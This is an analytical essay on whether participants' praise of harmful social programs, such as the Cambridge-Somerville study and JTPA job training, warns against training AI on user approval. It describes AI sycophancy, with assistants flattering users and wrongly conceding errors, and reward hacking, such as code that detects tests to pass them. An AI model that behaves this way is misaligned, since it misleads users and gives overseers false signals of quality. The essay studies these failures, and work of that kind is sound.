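# Limits of the comparison between satisfied participants in harmful social programs and AI trained on user approval

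## Satisfied participants, harmful programs and how AI is trained on approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. A user presses a thumbs-up button or picks the better of two replies, and the developer uses many of these judgements to adjust the model. A common warning about this practice comes from social policy, where evaluators have found programs that participants praised but that did not help them, or harmed them. If a man can be wrong about whether five years of counselling helped him, a user can be wrong about whether a chatbot's advice did, and a model that learns to win approval may learn to do harm that nobody complains about.

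The strength of the comparison depends on what evaluators of the social programs found and on how AI developers use user approval. The best-known social-policy case is a delinquency-prevention experiment that began near Boston in the 1930s.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who also taught social ethics at Harvard, started planning the study in 1935. He thought reformatories were failing, and he wanted to give boys a steady adult friend before they got into trouble with the law. Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts, according to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), a history of the study by the team that now runs it. The selectors took similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists then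 rated 650 boys on 142 variables, from physical health to discipline at home, and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the program and which got no special services.

The procedure had some flaws. Staff matched eight boys after the program had begun, and they assigned 40 brothers to the same group as the first brother in the family. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the study to drop 72 pairs, which left 253. Some boys were dropped partly because they cooperated poorly with their counsellors. If anything, that should have made the program look better, since the remaining controls had not been screened for cooperation.

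The boys received substantial help, of a kind most readers would expect to do some good. Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. Joan McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), the paper that made the study famous, reports that over half the boys were tutored in school subjects, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. For about a third, the counsellor's work centred on family problems. Most also joined the Boy Scouts, the YMCA or something similar.

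McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the study since the 1950s, traced the men when they were in their forties. She searched court, health and death records, sent out questionnaires and asked for interviews. The questionnaires asked the treated men whether the program had helped them, and about two-thirds of those who gave an opinion said it had. Evaluators call such answers, given by participants after a program, participant evaluations.

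The records pointed the other way. Nearly the same number of men in each group had a criminal record, 182 of the treated and 183 of the controls, but 78 percent of the treated offenders had committed at least two crimes, against 67 percent of the control offenders. That comes to about 20 extra repeat offenders in a group of 253. (The comparison leaves out men with no record at all. Set against all 253 men in each group, the shares are roughly 56 and 49 percent, and a simple test that ignores the pairing puts that difference a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

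The treated men also did worse on outcomes other than crime. They were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism and signs of mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to die before 35, to hold less prestigious jobs and to find their work unsatisfying. Northeastern University, which now hosts the study, adds on its project page that the treated men had not fared better on any outcome.

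The study became the textbook example in crime prevention of "iatrogenic" harm, meaning harm caused by the treatment itself, but that harm showed up in only one of four follow-ups. In 1948, three years after the program ended, 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, though the controls had more convictions in total (344 against 315). None of these differences was statistically significant.

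In the newest follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) searched death records through 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. Using the 235 pairs in which they could trace both members, they estimated that a treated man was 1.05 times as likely to have died as his partner, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.11. For death before 40 the ratio was 1.15, with an interval of 0.55 to 2.43. The early deaths that McCord reported therefore did not lead to a detectable difference in lifespan. But the second interval is very wide because so few men died young (18 treated, 14 controls), and it fits a program that cut early deaths by almost half about as well as one that doubled them. McCord also looked at deaths before 35, while the earliest cut-off in the new study was 40. The result removes a reason to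 believe the program did harm, but it doesn't show that the program was harmless.

There are further reasons to doubt the midlife findings. McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the men pair by pair, for reasons nobody now knows, and 26 men were missing from it. She repeated the work in 1981 with 241 complete pairs and again found harm, which resolves most of that concern. A remaining concern is that the coin toss seems to have slightly favoured the controls. Welsh and colleagues cite a later check in which the small initial differences between the groups favoured the controls on 19 of 20 variables. The baseline data published with the mortality study fit this, with fathers absent from 31 percent of treated boys' homes and 23 percent of controls'. Two other criminologists, David Farrington and David Hawkins, have suggested that the earlier harmful effects were rather weak.

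The program's effect on crime is still unsettled. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane described a re-analysis of midlife offending at a criminology conference, focusing on how the result varies with the measure of offending, but their abstract gives no numbers. In 2022 the team was still studying offending over the whole life course. *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) still reports harm in middle age and explains it by "peer deviancy", the idea that troubled boys teach one another bad habits when adults bring them together. McCord had found the harm concentrated among boys who went to summer camp. If this explanation is right, one of the most enjoyable parts of the program was also the damaging part, and the men's warm memories would not be surprising. But counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have chosen the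 ones already heading for trouble.

The men probably praised a program that harmed them on some outcomes in middle age, but that claim rests on modest differences. It is much safer to say that most of the men who gave an opinion credited the program with helping them, while four follow-ups over seventy years showed no reliable benefit on any outcome measured. This weaker claim is enough to raise the question about AI.

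### Approval, benefit and the counterfactual

Why might a man get this wrong about his own life? Take some stated outcome, such as the number of crimes he commits or his health at 45. Write *Y*₁ for how he does on that outcome with the program, and *Y*₀ for how the same man would have done without it. The second quantity is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person without the program (or, in the AI case, without the answer). His benefit is the difference:

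benefit = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

Nobody can observe both *Y*₁, a person's outcome with the program, and *Y*₀, the same person's outcome without it. A treated man knows *Y*₁ but has to guess at *Y*₀. He may accurately remember that he was a difficult boy, that a kind adult came into his life, and that he later held a job and raised a family, yet he might have done as well or better on his own. A randomized experiment avoids this problem for groups. Because a coin toss decided who got a counsellor, the control group's average outcome estimates what the treated group's average would have been without one.

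The study shows that the men's evaluations were a bad guide to the program's average effect on crime and health, but an average cannot show that any particular man misjudged his own case. If a program helped 170 men a little, left 50 as they were and seriously harmed 33, its average effect could be negative even though two-thirds of the participants truthfully reported that it had helped. The men may also have had in mind outcomes that McCord did not measure, such as having had someone to talk to at the age of twelve.

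With AI, the corresponding judgement is approval, a user's or rater's favourable verdict on an answer, given as a thumbs-up, a high rating or a choice between two answers. The approval-benefit gap is the difference between what people approve of and what benefits them. It can take two easily confused forms. People may approve of something that leaves them worse off than nothing would have, as the Cambridge-Somerville men may have done. Or they may prefer answer A to answer B when B would have served them better, even though both are better than no answer. The second form is milder but matters more in training, which works largely by ranking answers against each other. A model can drift toward worse but still helpful answers for a long time before it does anyone outright harm.

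### How approval enters the training of an assistant

To build an assistant, developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and train it to imitate examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, the stage that matters for this comparison. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, describes the process. The model writes responses to a prompt, and one or more reward signals score them. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many prompts.

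Everything depends on where the scores come from, and there are several quite different sources.

Paid raters compare or grade answers for a developer, usually under written guidelines. A rater can take time and look things up, but is generally judging an answer to someone else's question and will never experience the consequences of following it.

User feedback comes from the people who use the product, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users know their own situation, which raters don't know. But users follow no guidelines when they rate answers. Most never press either button, and those who do usually press one within moments of reading the answer.

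A reward model is a second model that learns to predict human judgements. People are too slow to score every response that reinforcement learning produces, so the developer collects a limited number of comparisons and trains the reward model to extend them. In the standard form it assigns each answer a number *r*, and the training fits those numbers so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

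If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. It does not take into account whether A is true or good for the person who asked. The scores reflect whatever raters reward, whether that is accuracy or a confident tone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training that makes a model more likely to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, score highly.

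Verifiable rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion, so flattery will not raise them. A program runs the model's code against a suite of tests, or a proof checker accepts or rejects the model's proof, and the result determines the score. Such a reward can still be incomplete, since code may pass every test and be useless for its purpose.

Developers combine these sources. OpenAI says its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. It adds that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user liking, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on liking, the careful answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering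 answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74. Training would then favour the flattering answer, although accuracy still has the larger weight and nobody decided to prefer flattery. OpenAI believed that a similar shift had occurred in the GPT-4o case, and that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal.

Developers also use approval after training. Before a release, a developer may run an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product on its users. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The randomization resembles the coin toss in Cambridge, and it is just as sound for finding out which version people like better. But McCord compared convictions and deaths across the two groups, while an A/B test of this sort compares approval, so it can establish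 very precisely that people prefer one version even when that version is worse for them.

In this setting, approval is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model toward a higher score on the proxy. Developers can increase it by training for longer or by relaxing the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose, as when a model writes code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs. Sycophancy, the most obvious way to hack an approval score, is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

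### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the warning runs as follows.

1. Participants in some social programs judged that the program had helped them, while comparison with a control group showed that on average it had not helped, or had done harm.
2. They could go wrong in this way because a participant sees what happened and has to guess at the counterfactual.
3. A person who rates an AI answer is in the same position: they see the answer, and perhaps what followed from it, but not how they would have fared without it or with a different one.
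4. Developers train assistants to produce answers that win approval, and use approval to help decide which versions to release.
5. Where approval and benefit come apart, this training and selection favour the answers that people approve of, and the other reward signals do not fully correct for it.

Conclusion: an assistant can become more popular with its users while becoming worse for them, and measures of approval will not reveal it.

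The Cambridge-Somerville study supports premise 1, with the reservations above, and illustrates premise 2. (Evaluations of job-training programs are another common source of support for premise 1.) It has no bearing on premises 4 and 5. Cabot's counsellors did not adjust their methods to earn better ratings from the boys, and the men gave their opinions three decades after the program had closed, too late to affect it. Any gap between approval and benefit therefore arose without anybody aiming for approval. AI training does aim for approval, which could make the AI case worse. People can misjudge what helps them, but the claim that training on their judgements will therefore make assistants harmful needs its own evidence, which no study of counselling can supply.

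Those who doubt the comparison propose three differences. Against premise 3, they argue that users can check many AI outputs by running the code or looking up the fact, whereas a boy had no way to check a counsellor's influence on his life. Against the conclusion, they say that a developer with hundreds of millions of users receives so much feedback that harms too rare or too slow for any one person to notice might still show up in the aggregate. Against premise 5, they add that on most tasks people bring to an assistant, the answers they approve of are usually the ones that benefit them, so training on approval would mostly make the answers better.

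## The view that the warning carries over to AI

People who think the warning carries over make two claims. The first is that we are bad at judging whether something has helped us, in a chat as much as in a counselling program. The best evidence about such judgements comes from labour economists who studied American job programs, not AI. The second claim, which comes from AI researchers, is that training a model on these judgements does more damage than just collecting them.

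### What participants in three job programs got wrong

The Cambridge-Somerville averages don't rule out that the men who praised the program were the ones it helped. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, looked for this pattern in three programs that other evaluators had already tested by random assignment.

The largest program operated under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which funded the main federal training scheme for poor Americans from 1982 to 1998. National Supported Work was smaller and more intensive, and served school dropouts, long-term welfare recipients, former addicts and former convicts. Connecticut's Jobs First, a welfare reform, limited most families to 21 months of cash assistance but let a parent who found work keep the full grant while earning less than the federal poverty level. MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated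 the reform, reports in *Jobs First* that nearly 5,000 single parents took part in the experiment.

To find out whether the right people credited a program, the economists had to estimate the benefit, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, separately for different kinds of people. Their method appears in an earlier working paper on the JTPA data, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2006). The JTPA experiment randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, about two-thirds of them to the program. The comparison with controls is as valid within any subgroup defined by facts recorded beforehand as it is overall. If treated women with little schooling and no recent job go on to earn $500 more than control women of the same description, then $500 is an estimate of what the program did for women like that. The economists handled many characteristics at once by fitting an equation of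 the form

*Y* = *a* + *b*·*D* + *c*·*X* + *d*·*D*·*X*

Here *Y* is an outcome such as earnings over 18 months, *D* is 1 for people assigned to the program and 0 for the controls, and *X* is a person's characteristics. The predicted benefit for a person with characteristics *X* is the predicted outcome when *D* is 1 minus the predicted outcome when *D* is 0, which equals *b* + *d*·*X*. The last step compared the predicted benefit for participants who said the program had helped with the predicted benefit for those who said it had not. If people have even a rough idea of what a program did for them, the predicted benefit should be higher in the first group.

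In the JTPA data it generally wasn't. The economists made the comparison 64 times, using eight measures of earnings and employment, four groups of participants and two sets of characteristics. By the count in Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's 2012 slides, also titled *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, seven results reached the 10 percent level of statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce, and four of those seven pointed the wrong way. The averages for the four groups, also from the slides, look no better:

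| Group | Said the program helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 ($379) |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 ($236) |
| Young men, 16 to 21 | 67% | −$777 ($463) |
| Young women, 16 to 21 | 72% | −$45 ($295) |

The survey asked people whether the training or other help had got them a job or made them better at one. Young men, for whom the program seems to have done worst, said yes slightly more often than adult women, for whom it did best. Only the women's gain is clearly different from zero, so the table is better evidence that opinions didn't match benefits than that the program hurt young men. More than half of the treated people with no earnings in those 18 months also said yes, though some may have had future jobs in mind.

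A second method gave more mixed results, which make it hard to use participants' opinions as a measure of benefit. The economists assumed that people would keep the same rank in the earnings distribution with or without the program, so they compared, for example, the treated person a quarter of the way up with the control person at the same rank. On that assumption, opinions correlated strongly with benefits among adult women (0.77) and hardly at all among adult men (0.08). The correlation was negative among young men (−0.45) and young women (−0.42).

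As with JTPA, Smith and colleagues found no consistent relation in National Supported Work between what participants said and what the program did for them. In Jobs First they found a modest positive relation, particularly among older participants, and they suspect that the wording of the question explains it. The Connecticut survey asked people how far they agreed that, because of the time limit, "I went to work sooner than I would have". This question names one specific outcome, which the respondent had some control over, and includes the counterfactual, which the JTPA question left people to supply for themselves. The 2012 slides list the population and the program as other possible explanations, and three programs are too few to choose among these explanations.

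### The lay scientist

Smith and colleagues explain why participants misjudge programs with an idea from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who described ordinary people as "lay scientists". When asked what caused something in their own lives, people do try to work it out, but they use whatever evidence is easy to get and whatever theories they share with their neighbours. Participants find it hard to estimate how their lives would have gone without a program, so they look at something easier.

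The JTPA data fit this account fairly well. People who received classroom training in a trade or subsidised on-the-job training, generally the most expensive services, were more likely to say the program had helped than people who got job-search help, which cost far less. They seem to have reasoned that a lot of help must do a lot of good. People who were earning more after the program also gave it more credit, although some of them would have earned as much anyway.

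The third cue was before-and-after change, which tends to overstate a program's benefits. People often apply for training just after their earnings have dropped, a pattern economists call Ashenfelter's dip, and many would have recovered without any help. Someone who compares this year's wages with last year's will therefore tend to credit the program with that recovery, so almost any program will look good.

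Memory can add to the error. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned interested psychology students to a three-week study-skills class or a waiting list. The class did not improve students' grades, but those who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list, mainly because they now remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Ross later warned that where such reports are the main sign of success, a "conspiracy of ignorance" can arise, in which both the helper and the person being helped wrongly believe that the help is working.

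On a more charitable reading, which the economists call subjective rationality, the participants may have been right about something else, such as job quality, confidence or the years after the survey ended. The JTPA data can't rule this out. For example, a trainee may have valued the classroom course because it was interesting. The estimates of benefit are also imprecise, so they would hide any weak relation between opinion and benefit. Smith and colleagues still conclude that nobody should rely on participant evaluations of the usual kind. The evidence supports that conclusion under either reading, at least for anyone who wants to know about jobs and wages.

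### The same cues in a chat

Each of these cues has a counterpart in a conversation with an assistant. The parallel rests on similarity and cannot be tested with the job-program data, but it is easy to follow.

In AI, the counterpart of effort received is the length and detail of a response. A user who asks how to handle a difficult landlord and gets two pages with a timetable, a draft letter and a list of statutes will feel well served, just as the trainee on the expensive course did. The trainee was at least right that somebody had spent money on him, but generating extra paragraphs takes almost no resources, so they are poorer evidence of real help than a classroom course was.

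Trainees who had a job credited the program, judging it by their current situation. AI users similarly judge an answer by its confidence, and feel that the problem is solved when the answer is clear and assured, even though wrong answers can sound as assured as right ones. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that paid raters also do this. When a question is beyond their expertise, raters fall back on fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility, and training then rewards the legal answer or code review that sounds right.

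People often turn to an assistant when they are worried or stuck, much as people often enter job training after a dip in earnings. The worry might have passed by the evening, or a friend might have answered the question. A user who notices only that they feel better after the conversation will credit the assistant with the whole improvement. Agreement and reassurance bring that relief quickly, and the user has little reason to suspect them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more than others and rated them as less biased.

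Holders of this view can also argue that a thumbs-up is a cruder measure than the survey questions that failed. Smith and colleagues distinguish participant evaluations, which are meant to estimate a program's effect against a counterfactual, from customer satisfaction scores, which record only how good people thought something was. A thumbs-up belongs with the satisfaction scores. Choosing between two answers does involve a comparison, but usually of how they read, before anyone has acted on either. Most JTPA participants could not tell whether the program had helped them even after 18 months.

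### Why selection could make the AI case worse

Participants' opinions of the job programs did not shape them. Suppose instead that Congress had funded each JTPA site according to the share of its participants who said the program had helped. A manager who wanted a bigger budget would have moved people out of job-search help and into classroom courses, hired warmer staff, and stopped telling applicants that they had picked a poor choice of trade. None of these changes would have to raise anyone's wages. Managers also had plenty of room to raise approval this way. After Smith and colleagues allowed for background and type of service, the chance that an adult man credited the program still varied by as much as 35 percentage points from one site to another. They suggest that friendliness, convenience and local hiring conditions may explain this variation, since differences in the program's effect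 probably do not. Managers who ignored approval would have lost money to those who chased it, and after a few rounds of funding the system would have been full of courses that participants found pleasant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies this kind of pressure to a model over a very large number of comparisons. A participant's mistaken belief about a job program introduced an error into a survey, whereas the same kind of mistake in training changes how the model behaves. Kazeev and Phan add that because the trained model goes out to everyone at once, even a 1 percent lean towards telling people what they want to hear would matter across billions of conversations.

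*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the standard citation for this argument. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

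To find out whether human judgements were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a model that predicted the human choice from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. When the researchers optimised answers more strongly for scores from the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The paper therefore supports the claim that people prefer answers that agree with them, other things equal, but gives much less support to the claim that more training on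 approval always increases flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow the claim further in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They graded how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the view that people simply like flattery.

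The Chatbot Arena figures are less comforting when broken down. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. The overall preference for validation rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Of the three datasets, this one most resembles feedback from a product's own users. In the Anthropic data, the preference instead fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as stakes rose, so the way a developer collects judgements seems to matter a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also mention a subtler way harm could arise. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

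### Grading by outcomes instead

Kazeev and Phan conclude that researchers should "optimize for outcomes, not approval". A developer would grade a business plan by whether the business survives, medical advice by the patient's health, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers, and would fix the measure before the model produces anything. Where nobody can observe the outcome, the developer would use a proxy that correlates with it. Their reason is that an outcome, "unlike a rater, cannot be flattered". A model can still exploit the gap between an outcome and its measurement, but they expect that gap to be narrower than with approval and think developers can shrink it further. One way is to use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probabilities they believe. Another is to check the steps of the work as well as the result,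 as a proof checker does.

They acknowledge a danger in their own proposal. A patient who has too much faith in a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so a model graded purely on health would learn to exaggerate how well treatments work. They call this the mirror image of sycophancy, since the model would be deceiving people for their own good and not for their approval. Their remedy is to treat honesty as a limit on what the model may do. If honesty were just one more term in the score, a model could lie and still score well when the health outcome was good enough.

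Grading an AI's advice by users' later outcomes doesn't show whether the advice helped, because a business can survive despite a bad plan. JTPA had the same problem. The government rewarded its sites for outcomes such as whether participants had jobs when they left and 13 weeks later. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that these measures had little if any relation to the program's actual effects, and that staff behaved strategically to improve them. Officials who counted jobs were making much the same mistake as participants who looked at their own pay. Avoiding it requires some estimate of how people would have fared otherwise, for instance by giving comparable users different advice at random and following them up. That is possible for some questions, but it is slow, and it can be intrusive or unethical when the advice concerns someone's health or marriage.

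### What the view has to assume

As with Cambridge-Somerville, the view's main weakness is that it infers an effect of training from programs that nobody reshaped to suit participants' opinions. Smith and colleagues therefore could not observe how such reshaping affects the benefit to participants. The closest case may be JTPA's successor under the Workforce Investment Act, where participant evaluations played a part in managing performance, but Smith and colleagues mention this only in passing and do not estimate its effects.

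The JTPA result is also easy to overread, because it showed no relation between opinion and benefit rather than an inverse one. If what pleases people is unrelated to what helps them, selecting for approval should leave average benefit roughly unchanged, while wasting a lot of effort on pleasantness. Training makes users worse off only if the features that win approval harm them. Agreeing with a mistaken belief about a drug dose plainly does, while an overlong answer to a question about pasta mostly wastes a minute. Some of what wins approval is good for people, as Sharma and colleagues found with truthfulness.

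Whether training on approval does net harm therefore depends on which features are easiest for a model to increase, and on how often those features harm the user. Experiments that train models on approval and then measure something other than approval offer evidence on these points, but the job programs do not.

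## The view that the warning misleads

Criminologists still teach the Cambridge-Somerville study because a kind and generous program seemed to do harm. If the treated boys had merely done no better than the controls, few people outside criminology would have heard of it. People who think the AI warning misleads can start by arguing that a case famous for its bad result can show that such results happen, but not how often. They can add that AI users can often test an answer immediately, that developers can train on signals that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that people with real work to do penalize bad answers. The evidence comes from criminologists, AI researchers and a software company who were writing about other things, so defenders of this view have to assemble the case themselves.

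### How often programs do harm

Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, estimated how often crime-prevention programs backfire. They used 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that reviews evaluations of social programs. The reviews covered 574 evaluations of programs for individuals, from parent training to boot camps, and every evaluation had a comparison group. Of 645 estimates of the effect on offending, 232 showed a benefit, 391 showed no clear effect and only 22 (3.4 percent) showed statistically significant harm. Each of the 22 came from a different study, so about one study in 26 found harm.

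Most of the harmful results came from programs that participants were unlikely to enjoy. Boot camps and drug courts produced ten of the 22. Scared Straight, which takes young people into prisons to frighten them out of crime, had the highest rate of harmful results (two of seven studies). Mentoring is the category closest to Cabot's program, and none of its 20 studies found harm.

The true rate could be lower or higher than 3.4 percent. If no program had any effect, a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level would still wrongly flag about 16 of 645 results as harmful, so chance may account for some of the 22. Ten of the 22 studies also found good or neutral results on other outcomes. But the count leaves out harms too small to detect, and evaluators commonly follow people for only 6 or 12 months, whereas McCord's midlife findings came thirty years after the program. The count also omits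 Cambridge-Somerville, because none of the 15 reviews included it.

Harm is rare in this sample, but about 61 percent of the estimates show no detectable effect. Welsh and Rocque did not look at participants' opinions, but the JTPA surveys roughly suggest that about two-thirds of participants praise a program whatever it does. If so, a program that its participants like has the same 3.4 percent chance of being harmful as any other, and the same 36 percent chance of being useful. Participants' satisfaction would then be no reason for either alarm or reassurance.

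### Ratings and results in classrooms and hospitals

Researchers have also studied whether satisfied users get better results in services more ordinary than crime prevention. Studies of university teaching give the warning some support. Many universities use student ratings to decide whom to hire and promote, assuming that students learn more from teachers they rate highly. The best test uses large courses whose sections have different teachers but the same final exam. If the assumption is right, sections with higher ratings should also have higher exam averages.

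An influential 1981 analysis of multi-section courses reported a correlation of 0.43 between student ratings and learning, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that this figure came largely from small studies. Many of the 97 studies they collected had fewer than ten sections, and the results of the small ones varied widely. Two studies with five sections each reported correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. A small study needs a large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published small studies tend to exaggerate the correlation.

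The correlation across all 97 studies was 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after a correction for this bias. At 0.12, ratings account for only about 1 percent of the variation in exam results. In the 34 studies that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues think students are poor judges of how much they have learned, partly because the weakest students tend to overestimate themselves the most. The finding is close to the AI case in one respect, because the students were in effect judging alternative ways of doing the same job, as a rater does when ranking answers.

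Hospitals look better. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, examined 55 studies and found that good patient experience consistently went with safer and more effective care. The outcomes they covered, as a summary of the review lists them, included objectively measured health, taking medicines as prescribed, use of screening and length of hospital stay. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, 77 percent of the results were positive, 22 percent showed no association and under 1 percent were negative. (These must be percentages of individual associations, because 1 percent of 55 studies is less than one study.)

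Newer work on safety is less encouraging. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, reviewed 30 studies. Seven found a consistent positive association between experience and safety, six found no association, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that worse experience went with better safety. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

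*Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared patient ratings with the safety grades that the Leapfrog rating scheme gave to 1,390 American hospitals. Patients' overall rating averaged 3.34 out of 5 at hospitals with an A and fell steadily to 1.57 at those with an F, of which there were only seven. These are averages for whole hospitals, so they don't show that the happiest patients in a hospital got the safest care. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026) found generally positive links across 220 hospital studies, but this result is partly circular because the paper counted patient satisfaction as one of the outcomes.

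*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a well-known study based on a national survey of 51,946 American adults, offers some evidence for the warning. As Cardiology Today (2012) reported, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a death rate 26 percent higher than the least satisfied quarter over an average of 3.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 53 percent. The most satisfied patients also spent 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs. This fits the warning about AI if doctors please patients by giving them treatment they don't need. But very sick patients may also see their doctors more and feel more grateful to them. According to UCLA slides criticising the study, health care could have prevented only 21 percent of the 1,287 deaths. More than half of the patients with the best experiences also reported worse ones a year later, which makes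 it harder to attribute later deaths to their initial satisfaction.

A plausible reason for the difference between teaching and hospitals is what people can observe. A patient can report whether a nurse explained the pills clearly, and clear explanations help keep patients safe. A student has to estimate how much they learned and how much they would have learned from someone else. If this is right, approval should follow benefit fairly well when people can observe what produces the benefit, and poorly when they have to infer it.

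The job-training programs best answer the complaint about selected cases. Smith and colleagues chose them because evaluators had already run experiments on them, not because they had hurt anyone, and participants' opinions still had little consistent relation to how much they benefited. The complaint therefore weakens the claim that popular services are often harmful, but it does little to resolve the doubt about whether approval measures benefit.

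### Trying an answer on the spot

AI users can often judge whether help worked much better than participants in a social program can. Someone whose spreadsheet formula returns an error can ask an assistant for a corrected one, paste it in and see the right total within a minute. Unlike a dip in earnings, a broken formula does not recover by itself, so the user knows *Y*₀ (a broken formula) about as well as *Y*₁ (a working one). People also use assistants repeatedly, so they can learn which kinds of answer tend to fail, whereas a Cambridge-Somerville boy went through the program once.

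Comparing two answers side by side should make judgement easier still. Write *Y*(A) for how the user does after following answer A, and *Y*(B) for how the same user does after following answer B. The difference in benefit between the two answers is

(*Y*(A) − *Y*₀) − (*Y*(B) − *Y*₀) = *Y*(A) − *Y*(B)

A developer who only needs to rank answers does not need to know what would have happened without any answer, because that outcome cancels out when the answers are compared. The trainees could not make this kind of comparison, because nobody could go through the same year once with a classroom course and once with job-search help.

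But a user comparing two answers sees only the texts, and has to guess at *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) unless they try both. A programmer can run both versions of a function, but a tenant can send the landlord only one letter and will never find out how the landlord would have replied to the other. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), makes the same objection to the usual way of training assistants, saying that an expert who picks the best of several answers judges them "in absence of their consequences".

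A successful test may still measure the wrong outcome. A student who copies a correct solution into a homework assignment can immediately confirm that it is correct, but may still do worse in the exam than a student whose assistant made them work it out. Users can quickly check whether an answer works, but they still have to notice and care about how it affects them later.

### Training on results instead of opinions

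If developers train AI on results, it matters less whether users can judge its work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI progress comes most easily where results can be checked. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do, and some are much harder to check. Wei writes that anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

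Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
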